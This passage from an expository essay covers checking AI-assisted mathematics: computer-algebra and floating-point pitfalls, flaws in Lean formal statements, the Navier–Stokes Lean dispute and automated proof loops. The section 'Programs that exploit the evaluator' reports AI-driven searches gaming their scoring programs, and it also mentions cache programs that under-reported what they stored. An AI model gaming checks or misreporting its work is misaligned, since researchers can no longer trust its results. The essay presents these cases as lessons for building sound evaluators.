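for p in [(0, 0, -h/2), (1, -3*h, 13*h), (-1, 3*h, 13*h)]:
    print(F.subs(dict(zip((x, y, z), p))).T)
```

The first `print` command computes and expands the determinant, and everything cancels except −2. The loop then applies the map to the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), and all three go to (−1/4, 0, 0). This part is easy to do by hand. For example, at the second point the third polynomial gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, so no inverse exists and the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

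The determinant has to equal −2 everywhere, so evaluating it at a few points would not be enough. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, points out that three polynomials of degree seven would normally give a determinant of degree up to 18. Such a polynomial has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and here they must all be zero. A computer can check the example in a moment, but Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, because each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

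Evaluating the determinant at enough points would also prove the result. If a polynomial has degree at most 18 in each of three variables and equals −2 at all 6,859 points of a 19 × 19 × 19 grid, then it equals −2 everywhere. A finite check can prove a claim about infinitely many cases when a theorem like this one shows that the checked cases imply the rest.

People could therefore confirm the counterexample almost immediately. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short verification in Mathematica. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 21 July 2026) checks the map in the proof assistant Isabelle. It defines differentiation of polynomials inside Isabelle, so the result does not depend on a computer algebra system. It also proves that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample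 in every higher dimension. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs further examples in three, four and five dimensions. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

Polynomial calculations, like this determinant, follow rules that hold for all values of the variables. Many other symbolic steps hold only under conditions that an algebra system may leave out. For example, Mathematica integrates xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is undefined for n = −1, where the integral is the logarithm of x. Replacing √(x²) with x is also wrong when x is negative. A symbolic derivation that uses such steps is strong evidence, but it becomes a proof only when someone has checked the exceptions.

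### When numbers agree but are not equal

Programs often test whether two expressions are equal by computing both to many digits. The number e^(π√163) shows how this can go wrong. Its value is

```
262537412640768743.99999999999925...
```

which is within 10⁻¹² of a whole number but is not one. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and this number has 18 before the decimal point. At that size, floating-point numbers are 32 apart and all of them are whole. A program that used this arithmetic to ask whether e^(π√163) is whole would answer yes, as it would for any other number of that size. Higher precision helps only if it is high enough. Rounded to 29 significant digits, the number still ends in a string of zeros, and the difference first appears at 30 digits.

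This near miss is not a matter of chance. Number theory gives the formula

```
e^(π√163) = 640320³ + 744 − 196884/e^(π√163) + much smaller terms
```

and the third term is only about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³. The same special property of 163 explains why n² + n + 41 produces so many primes in a row: the discriminant of that polynomial is 1 − 4 × 41 = −163. A calculation of how rarely random numbers agree to 12 decimal places would be misleading here, because mathematical constants are not random.

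Numerical agreement can be strong evidence when somebody predicted the formula in advance and it matches to hundreds of digits. It is weak evidence when the formula came from a large search, because among a million candidates, one will probably match about six digits by luck.

Three remedies can turn a numerical check into a proof. The first is exact rational arithmetic, which stores numbers as fractions. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, whereas 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10. Fractions are slower to work with, can grow very long, and cannot represent numbers such as √2 or π exactly. Georgiev and colleagues, working on a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, used both a fast but unreliable floating-point checker and a slower but more trustworthy version that used fractions.

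The second is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outward, so the true value stays between them. If an interval calculation places e^(π√163) between …743.9999999999992 and …743.9999999999993, that proves the number is not whole. Intervals can prove that two numbers differ, but usually not that they are equal. For example, squaring the interval from 1.414 to 1.415, which contains √2, gives an interval from 1.999396 to 2.002225, which contains 2 but also 2.001. But if a separate argument shows that the result must be a whole number, an interval containing only one whole number determines its value.

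The third is a proved error bound. Suppose a program has to confirm that a function is never negative between 0 and 1, but can test it only at points a distance h apart. If the function's slope is never steeper than L, its value can change by at most Lh/2 between any point and the nearest tested one. So if the function is at least Lh/2 at every tested point, it is never negative in between.

Only some of AlphaEvolve's results have a proof of this kind. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The computed positions had tiny overlaps, but the researchers could prove that an exact arrangement exists if the total overlap is at most 10⁻²⁰. They also searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere that give the correct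 average for every polynomial up to a given degree. They accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸ as a candidate and left the proof that an exact design exists nearby to future work.

The result that can be proved may be slightly weaker than the numerical estimate. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor, AlphaEvolve found a shape with an estimated volume of 1.84. The researchers could prove that its volume is at least 1.81, which is still more than the 1.74 and 1.77 they estimated for the two earlier candidates.

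### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Gaps in a code check are much more likely to be exploited when a search uses the check as its target. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, and a fixed program called the evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system keeps the highest-scoring versions and has the model rewrite those. After thousands of rounds, the search is likely to have found any gap in the evaluator that raises the score.

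Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they attempted, the evaluator used numerical integration, which estimates an integral from a function's values at sample points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with very irregular functions, for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. The researchers later had success on similar problems by allowing only step functions with steps of a fixed width, and they write that they would use the same restriction if they tried this problem again.

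Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can contain, given the proportion of possible links that are present. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath. But the true minimum curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line between them passes below it, through combinations that no network can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its points where this made the area smaller. The researchers noticed because the area was smaller than a known theorem allows.

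They repaired the evaluator with a proved bound. Removing links never adds triangles, and adding links raises the proportion of triangles by at most three times the increase in the proportion of links. Each proposed network therefore gives an upper limit on the minimum proportion of triangles at every other density. The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. On an open problem, they would have had no theorem to use to detect the error.

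Other fixes limited what a candidate could do. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a candidate could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the evaluator required the cylinders to touch inside a cube of side 100. In another problem, programs had to guess a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. The best programs came to phrase their questions so that the model revealed it, so the researchers restricted the model to yes-or-no answers.

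A surprising score can also mean that the researchers are wrong. In one case, they thought they knew exactly which constants made an inequality about the roots of polynomials true, but AlphaEvolve's results indicated that others worked too. The researchers had overlooked the effect of requiring the roots to add up to zero. They stated two corrected inequalities as conjectures, and another mathematician later proved both.

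An evaluator can also reward success on too narrow a set of cases. For an olympiad problem about tiling square grids, the researchers asked for a method that worked for every size but scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes but performed inconsistently on others.

Later experiments had similar problems. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve to study a procedure that removes the singular points of a geometric shape, such as places where it crosses itself, one step at a time. One way to prove that such a procedure ends is to find a ranking function, a measure of the remaining singular points that keeps decreasing. In the first few runs, some candidates used signals that change with time, such as a count of objects that earlier steps had created. A function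 that just counts down over time would pass without measuring the singular points. Bérczi restricted candidates to a fixed list of features and required identical inputs to give identical outputs.

After these repairs, a candidate passed on all 71 test shapes, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. He enlarged the test set to 100 shapes, including the new counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a function that passed on all 100. He conjectures that it works more generally.

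In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) had the evaluator for three problems randomly relabel each test case several times and count the worst, or nearly the worst, result. This stops a program from succeeding because of a lucky labeling. He also ran about ten short experiments on each problem instead of one long one, partly to close loopholes between runs.

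*Evolving Local Corrections* also reports that searches tend to stall if the evaluator gives no credit for partial progress. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), for example, a strict evaluator accepted a better value for a mathematical constant only if it could certify that value. An evolutionary search using Claude Opus 4.7 produced 103 programs, of which 88 passed with the starting value, 15 failed, and none found a better value. Most changes were cosmetic. A sensible compromise is to guide the search with a lenient score and then apply a strict check to whatever it finds.

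The strict check should also measure everything itself. *Vulcan* (2025) gives an example from computer systems, where a language model wrote 50 programs for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently used data. Each program had to report how much extra information it stored about each item, and all 50 reported too little. The evaluator credited them with improvements of 3% to 5.1% over a simple standard method, and people found the problem only when they read the code.

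### Errors in the check itself

Programs that check claims have bugs, and so do the libraries they call. While working on the moving sofa problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that standard software for intersecting three-dimensional shapes built up errors that were hard to control, and often failed after thousands of operations. They instead represented the sofa as a cloud of points and proved which ones stayed inside the corridor throughout.

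Algebra systems can be wrong even in exact arithmetic. In 2014, Antonio Durán, Mario Pérez and Juan Luis Varona reported that Mathematica gave wrong determinants for some matrices of large whole numbers, and sometimes gave two different answers for the same matrix. Repeating an important calculation in a second, separately written system is an easy way to catch such errors, and is one reason to trust the determinant in the Jacobian counterexample.

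A second system does not help if both programs test the wrong thing. This is the main danger when one model writes both a claim and its test, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose a model treats 1 as a prime number and claims that every even number from 2 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes. Its test would accept 2 as 1 + 1 and report that the claim holds in all 500 cases. A test with the standard definition of a prime would fail at the first case. The computer would run the faulty test correctly, so rerunning it would give the same result.

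Models already write many evaluators. Bérczi produced those for his ranking functions largely with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, then repeatedly checked and edited the code himself. This is practical because a checking program is often much shorter than the search whose results it checks, and it stays fixed while thousands of candidates change. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system that keeps its verifier separate from the solver that the model rewrites. This stops the model from changing the test to suit its answer, but it would not correct a test that was wrong from the start.

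It helps to try any test, whoever wrote it, on cases with known answers, including some that should fail. A primality test should reject 1 and 1,681. In the Jacobian program, changing the −3 in the third polynomial to −2 should stop the determinant from being constant, and it does. When y = 0, the determinant becomes −2 + 3x²z. If a test still passes after the object it checks has been deliberately broken, its earlier passes are not evidence that the original was correct.

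## Making the formal statement say what the informal claim says

Lean's kernel can accept a proof of the wrong theorem, just as a program can test the wrong property, because it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the author meant. A formal statement is a faithful formalization if, together with its definitions, it means what the informal claim means. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that as AI gets better at finding proofs, the work of ensuring correctness shifts from the proof to the statement.

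### Mistakes that make a theorem easier

Xena's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows a, b and c to be 0. Instead of switching to `ℕ+`, an author can keep `ℕ` and add the missing conditions:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Each arrow adds a hypothesis. In English, the statement is "For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if a, b and c are positive and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ." Excluding only the case where a, b and c are all 0 would not be enough, because a = 0 and b = c = 1 gives 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. The condition on c is redundant, since aⁿ + bⁿ is positive whenever a and b are, but it keeps the formal statement close to the usual wording, which makes the two easier to compare.

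The original mistake would probably do little harm, because a prover that looked for a counterexample would soon find the zeros. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds.

For example, a perfect number is one that equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. The following code appears to say that none is:

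```
def MyPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

def NoOddPerfect : Prop := ∀ n > 1, Odd n → ¬ MyPerfect n
```

In Mathlib, `n.divisors` includes n itself. The divisors of any number n above 1 therefore add up to at least n + 1, so no such number, odd or even, satisfies the definition. A model could prove `NoOddPerfect` in a few lines, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. The author should have written `n.properDivisors`, which leaves n out.

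### How much a reader has to check

How much work it takes to check a formal statement depends on its definitions and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem's statement needs only two and uses only natural numbers and arithmetic from Mathlib.

The Hodge conjecture, a problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, is much harder to state. Mathlib does not yet define some of the concepts the statement needs. Someone has submitted a formal statement of it to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean. According to Xena, that statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mistake in any of the definitions could change what the formal statement means without changing its last few lines.

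The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of it. The formal statement is five lines long, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. A reader checking the statement can skip most of those lines, but about 5,600 contain definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups. Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

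Some of the difficulty comes from ordinary notation, which can have more than one formal meaning. Ma's (2026) course notes, *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, list six formal readings of the integral of f(x) from a to b. In one, the integral has a direction, so swapping a and b changes its sign. In another, it is an integral over the set of numbers that are at least a and at most b. The integral of the constant 1 from 1 to 0 is −1 in the first reading and 0 in the second, because the set is empty. The two readings agree whenever a is less than b, so a translator can easily choose the wrong one without noticing.

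Sometimes a comparison is impossible because the code does not contain the main theorem. Xena reports that this happens with about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Still, at most about 87% of the 290 have a faithful formal statement of their main result, and the share is lower if any of the others contain mistakes.

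### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

A formal statement can be faithful even if the Lean proof differs from the written one. After OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, people argued publicly about how much such a difference matters. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether smooth solutions in three dimensions always remain smooth. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean version.

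OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that contains the Lean code, describes two results, which correspond to two of the alternatives in the official problem. The first is that, for a fluid filling all of space with any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. The second is the same except that the fluid's motion repeats periodically in space and the condition on energy is unnecessary. But Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Even an exact match between a formal statement and the official wording does not show that the wording captured what mathematicians wanted to know.

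Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, raised a different objection, about the written argument. They point out that people use "autoformalization" for two tasks. In one, the theorem already has a faithful formal statement, and an AI system turns a written proof into Lean code. It succeeds if Lean accepts the result without `sorry` or extra axioms. The other task is to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and proof keeps its meaning. This is much harder, and it is necessary for using Lean to check whether the written argument is right.

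Lean can accept a proof of a theorem even when the written proof it was meant to formalize is wrong. For example, the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. They asked ChatGPT-6 to put this argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. When an AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, the process favors repairing or replacing a faulty argument.

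They then compared two estimates in the Navier–Stokes paper with the closest theorems in the Lean code. One estimate concerns an equation in which a known function F determines an unknown function. The paper bounds the unknown function's derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean theorem requires derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is weaker.

The difference comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs break F into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid, and both require the waves' contributions to have a finite total. In two dimensions, terms of size 1/|k|ᵖ have a finite total if p is greater than 2. Solving the equation lowers p by 1 and taking m derivatives lowers it by m, so using m + 4 derivatives of F gives p = 3 and using m + 5 gives p = 4, both of which are enough. The written estimate therefore appears to be correct, and the Lean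 code proves a weaker version of it.

The other estimate bounds the effect of pressure at large distances, as a step towards showing that two solutions are the same. The paper cites a theorem about certain operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators, together with an inequality that bounds a function by its derivatives, so its bound has an extra term that depends on how sharply the velocity varies. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

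Bastounis and colleagues agree that neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. They object that Lean's check of one argument does not verify a different one. The Lean code does not contain the m + 4 estimate, so someone who wanted to use that estimate in later work could not rely on the code.

The mismatches are also not evidence that the written proof is wrong. Reed (2026) covered the dispute for the news site El-Balad in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*. The full headline contains the phrase "proof error", which is misleading because the article quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong." He added that they were not calling it correct either. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), published before the critique, reported that mathematicians believed the written proof was technically correct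 but found it very hard to read.

Reed also writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. But the repository's description refers only to formalizations of the "results" in the papers, which could mean just the main theorems. Reed leaves open whether OpenAI will revise the Lean code or defend it.

Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a Lean translation may offer no confidence in the original argument. A formal lemma that is equivalent to a written one, or stronger, confirms that the written lemma is true. How well the Lean code checks the paper therefore depends on how many of the lemmas match, and two examples are not enough to determine that. Authors could make the comparison much easier by stating each numbered lemma of the paper in Lean and proving the main theorem from those lemmas.

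### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on faithful translation. In their example, a textbook author picks an equation with a parameter n and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if, for some n, the equation has no solution.

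Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so N does not exist. Lean code can hide this problem by using Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. N then becomes 0 and r becomes 1, and Lean proves the identity for a number that the text failed to define.

For equations with nine or more unknowns, no program can decide in every case whether N exists. Even a program that could determine whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem, which no program can solve in general) could not do this. More complicated definitions of the same kind make the task harder without limit. Therefore, no translator can correctly determine for every text whether a faithful translation exists.

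This is weak evidence of how well AI can translate ordinary papers. The theorem allows a translator to answer "I don't know". In the textbook example, the translator could refuse to translate the definition unless it found a proof that N exists. It would sometimes refuse a legitimate definition, but it would never invent a number. Similarly, AI systems prove theorems even though no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof.

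### How often translations are faithful

ProofNetVerif, a benchmark from 2025, contains formal translations of undergraduate mathematics that people labeled as faithful or unfaithful. Li and colleagues used the 1,303 translations in its test set that still compile with their version of Lean. The original labelers had judged 471 of them (36%) faithful. Li and colleagues reviewed those 471 and relabeled 102 as unfaithful, which left 369 (28%). The most common defect was an extra claim that the reference version did not make.

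Not all 102 changes correct a human error, because the original labelers compared each translation with the informal text, while Li and colleagues compared it with a trusted formal version. The translations come from models from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better. But every translation in the set compiles, so these figures show that compiling is weak evidence that a translation means the same thing as the informal claim.

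A much larger attempt in 2026 also went badly. That spring, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues recount what Lean users found when they examined some of the books. For one book, Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved the results that were already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Meta's project included faithfulness checks, but AI models did most of them. Two books are too few to give a failure rate for all 26, but they show that a translator and its AI reviewers can fail together on a large scale.

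AI agents seem to be particularly weak at definitions. Li and colleagues cite an expert review of one agent's formalization, in which Vasily Ilin and Brian Nugent found that the agent was worse at choosing definitions than at filling in proofs.

*FaithformBench* (2026) contains 102,272 Lean translations of single reasoning steps, produced by four models that each translated the same 25,568 steps. A language model had altered some of the steps beforehand, so researchers can see whether a translator reproduces an altered step or repairs it, as ChatGPT-6 did with the polynomial.

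### Ways to check a statement

A person can write the formal statement before any model starts on the proof. The model then cannot switch to an easier theorem, and a tool can later confirm that the finished proof has the agreed statement. Li and colleagues note that several large projects have formalized the statements of their main results before the proofs. But human-approved statements can still be wrong. Audits that Li and colleagues cite found benchmark statements that omitted a hypothesis, used a different kind of number, or were trivially true.

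Reading a formal statement takes far less skill than writing a proof. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe a game they used to teach colleagues to read Lean statements. A language model gives two Lean versions of a theorem, one correct and one with a subtle error, and the players have to find the error. The game suits mathematicians who want to check their own results, since they already know what the theorem should say.

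New definitions need to be tested as well as read. A test lemma is a small formal theorem that should hold if a definition is right. For the perfect numbers above, one test is that 6 is perfect. The faulty definition fails it, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Changing `divisors` to `properDivisors` fixes this, but the new definition fails another test, that 0 is not perfect, because Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors and an empty sum is 0. Mathlib's own definition therefore also requires n to be positive. For the sporadic groups, a test could confirm the known sizes, such as the 7,920 elements of the smallest one.

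Proving a difficult theorem also tests its definitions. According to Xena, Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the classification is correctly stated. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that covered too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

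Another method is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary prose and compare the result with the original claim. This helps mathematicians who don't read Lean understand the code, but the translation can contain its own mistakes, as Bastounis and colleagues point out. A model given the name `FermatsLastTheorem` may write down the famous theorem even if the code expresses a different statement. It is therefore safer to remove names and comments first, use a model that has not been given the original claim, and have a person make the comparison.

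### Proving two formal statements equivalent

Two people or models can also formalize the same claim separately and then try to prove that their versions imply each other. This can reveal a mistake that only one made. It does not help if both misread the text in the same way, so the two versions should come from sources that are unlikely to share mistakes.

An equivalence proof can also fail to show that two statements mean the same thing. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, because Mathlib proves both. To show that one implies the other, a prover can prove the second directly without using the first. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs of unrelated statements.

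Li and colleagues therefore restrict what counts as an equivalence proof. Each statement must lead to the other through a chain of permitted steps:

- rearranging its logic, such as swapping the two halves of "A and B";
- rewriting part of it with an equation or equivalence from the library;
- changing variables, which includes passing from a general claim to a special case;
- weakening it, for example by dropping one half of "A and B".

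Weakening is safe because the chain back from the weaker statement would then have to recover what the first chain dropped.

Their program searches for such chains and audits each proof it finds. One audit repeats the proof without the starting statement. If the proof still works, the starting statement was not needed, so the program rejects the proof.

They also had GPT-5.6 Sol write equivalence proofs for 511 pairs of statements, mostly from ProofNetVerif, and a second program audited the results. After the review, 407 pairs counted as equivalent and 104 as non-equivalent. The table compares the two programs with BEq+, an earlier method that restricts the search for a proof but examines the finished proof less closely.

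| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 407) | Non-equivalent pairs accepted (of 104) |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 | 2 |
| Li's search program | 266 | 0 |
| Model-written proofs, audited (best prompt) | 330 | 0 |

When the prompt allowed any proof that compiled, the model proved both directions for 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the audit rejected all 45. On another set of 100 non-equivalent pairs, chosen or built to fool such methods, BEq+ accepted 54 as equivalent. The search program accepted none with its four audits on and 35 with them off.

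These figures may overstate the new programs' performance. Li and colleagues reviewed 88 of the 102 relabeled pairs because their own programs had failed to accept them, although a person made every final decision. The search program accepted 51% of the equivalent pairs in the ProofNetVerif test set under the original labels and 66% after the review. It accepted no non-equivalent pairs under either set of labels, but zero false acceptances among 104 pairs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

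Even the best method missed 77 equivalent pairs, so a rejection does not mean that two statements differ. And a translation that copies a mistake from the reference version will pass.

For an open problem, the best time to compare two formalizations is before anyone has proved either of them. A prover that can prove both statements separately, or refute both, can show that they are equivalent without relating their meanings. If it can't settle either statement, it has to relate their meanings to prove the equivalence.

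## Producing a machine-checked proof: method, cost and coverage

Once someone has written a faithful formal statement, the remaining task is to replace its `sorry` with a proof that Lean accepts. Until recently people did this by hand, and a difficult theorem could take a team years. AI models now do most of this work, and the cost depends on how difficult the proof is and how much of the necessary mathematics is already in the library.

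### The basic loop

A model proves a theorem in Lean much as a programmer gets a program to run. It writes a proof, Lean compiles the file and reports any problems, and the model changes the proof and tries again. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the model first writes:

```
theorem sum_of_odds (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
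  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The two `obtain` lines use the definition of an odd number to write a as 2m + 1 and b as 2n + 1. The last line uses a tactic called `omega` to try to prove that a + b = (m + n) + (m + n). Lean reports an error on this line because a + b is 2m + 2n + 2. The model changes `m + n` to `m + n + 1`, and the file compiles.

Besides errors, Lean returns open goals, which are the statements still to be proved, together with the facts available for proving them. A hard theorem can take thousands of edits, and the record of them soon becomes too long for a model to process at once. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, describe how a simple system from Meta deals with this:

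1. The model edits a working file. Lean compiles it after every edit and returns errors and open goals.
2. The model submits the file when it considers the proof complete, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
3. A separate program checks that the proof is complete and that the statement has not changed.
4. If the file fails, a model summarizes what it has proved so far, which attempts failed and which library theorems were useful. The next round starts from the current file and this summary.
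5. The loop ends when a file passes or the budget runs out.

One successful run of h1 needed 1,123 summaries, and the longest successful run took 95 hours. The model's writing takes most of the time in such a loop. In *Eureka* (2026), a free proving service that runs on a university supercomputer, it takes 86% of the run time, and Lean's checking takes 9%.

If the loop uses up its budget without finding a proof, the theorem may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the model. Many systems therefore also accept a proof of its negation, so that the loop can disprove false conjectures.

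Repairing a failed proof often works better than starting again, but it depends on the model. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, gave 14 models 32 tries at each of 100 theorems, either as independent attempts or as successive repairs using Lean's error messages. On 50 competition problems, repair solved 7.7 percentage points more on average. On 50 theorems that depend on definitions and lemmas introduced just before them, it solved 1.4 points fewer on average. Results there ranged from 22 points more for Claude Opus 4.7 to 24 points fewer for Gemini 3 Flash. Klingner and colleagues suspect that some models cannot hold enough information about their earlier errors. But their prompt included only the latest attempt and its error messages, so no model could see the earlier ones. The summaries in h1 are meant to prevent this.

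### Lemmas, search, parallel agents and written proofs

Long proofs are easier to find in pieces. A model can write an outline in which each lemma ends in `sorry`, and Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. The model then works on one lemma at a time. If a lemma turns out to be false, only the parts of the outline that use it have to change.

Models also need to search Mathlib, because they often guess the names of its theorems. Klingner and colleagues found proofs that cited `Padic.valuation_nonneg`, which sounds plausible but does not exist. The h1 system lets the model search Mathlib by meaning, by the form of a statement or by exact text, and test small fragments of a proof separately. Such tools can matter as much as the choice of model. On 100 competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier loop with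 less efficient tools, but did better in h1 at the same budget.

Several agents can work in parallel. If they all try to prove the same theorem independently, the user can stop when the first one succeeds, but the agents repeat much of one another's work. On five open Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found that continuing one attempt could be cheaper than starting new ones. Parallel work saves more when each agent works on a different lemma.

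Starting from a written proof helps with this, because the author has already divided the argument into lemmas. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) explains how he formalizes research papers on differential equations. One agent manages the project. If several proofs have been published, it first has another agent find the easiest one to formalize. It then draws up a dependency graph showing which lemmas each result relies on. The agents state the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and freeze their wording. Up to 12 agents then write the proofs. Armstrong gives most of this work to a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, which gets about 80% of it right, and has stronger models fix the rest.

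The same approach can check proofs that AI has written in ordinary prose. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized two papers on Erdős problems, one of which includes a solution found by Aletheia. The Lean code contains 302 lemmas and theorems in about 27,000 lines. The system in *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) stops whenever a statement has more than one possible reading, so that the paper's author can clarify it. If a model wrote the paper, there may be nobody who can do this.

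### The Erdős and OEIS experiments

A model can also search for a proof directly in Lean, without a written proof to follow. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the first large test of this on open problems in May 2026. They used AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, and compared four versions of its agent:

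| Agent | How it works |
|---|---|
| A (basic) | Subagents run the loop independently with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| B | Like A, but subagents can ask AlphaProof, a specialized prover, to fill gaps |
| C | Like A, but subagents share a pool of partial proofs and build on the best ones |
| D (full) | Combines the additions in B and C |

The shared pool needs a way to rank partial proofs, but Lean checks only whether a proof is complete. Agents C and D therefore have a cheaper model compare partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and convert the comparisons into ratings like those used in chess.

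The team ran agent D on the 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and experts checked that each statement matched the original problem. That figure excludes the 344 failures. If a failure cost as much as a success on average, the whole experiment cost about 39 times that figure per solved problem.

One of the nine, problem 125, concerns the sums made by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. Mathematicians had wondered since 1996 whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The agent proved that their share comes arbitrarily close to zero for some large ranges. It first proved a version that defined the share differently, which led the team to correct the formal statement. The agent then proved the corrected version.

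Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements come from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, now lists a fifth as solved, although one part of it depends on the meaning of "density". The other two remain open because the agent proved only some parts or a variant.

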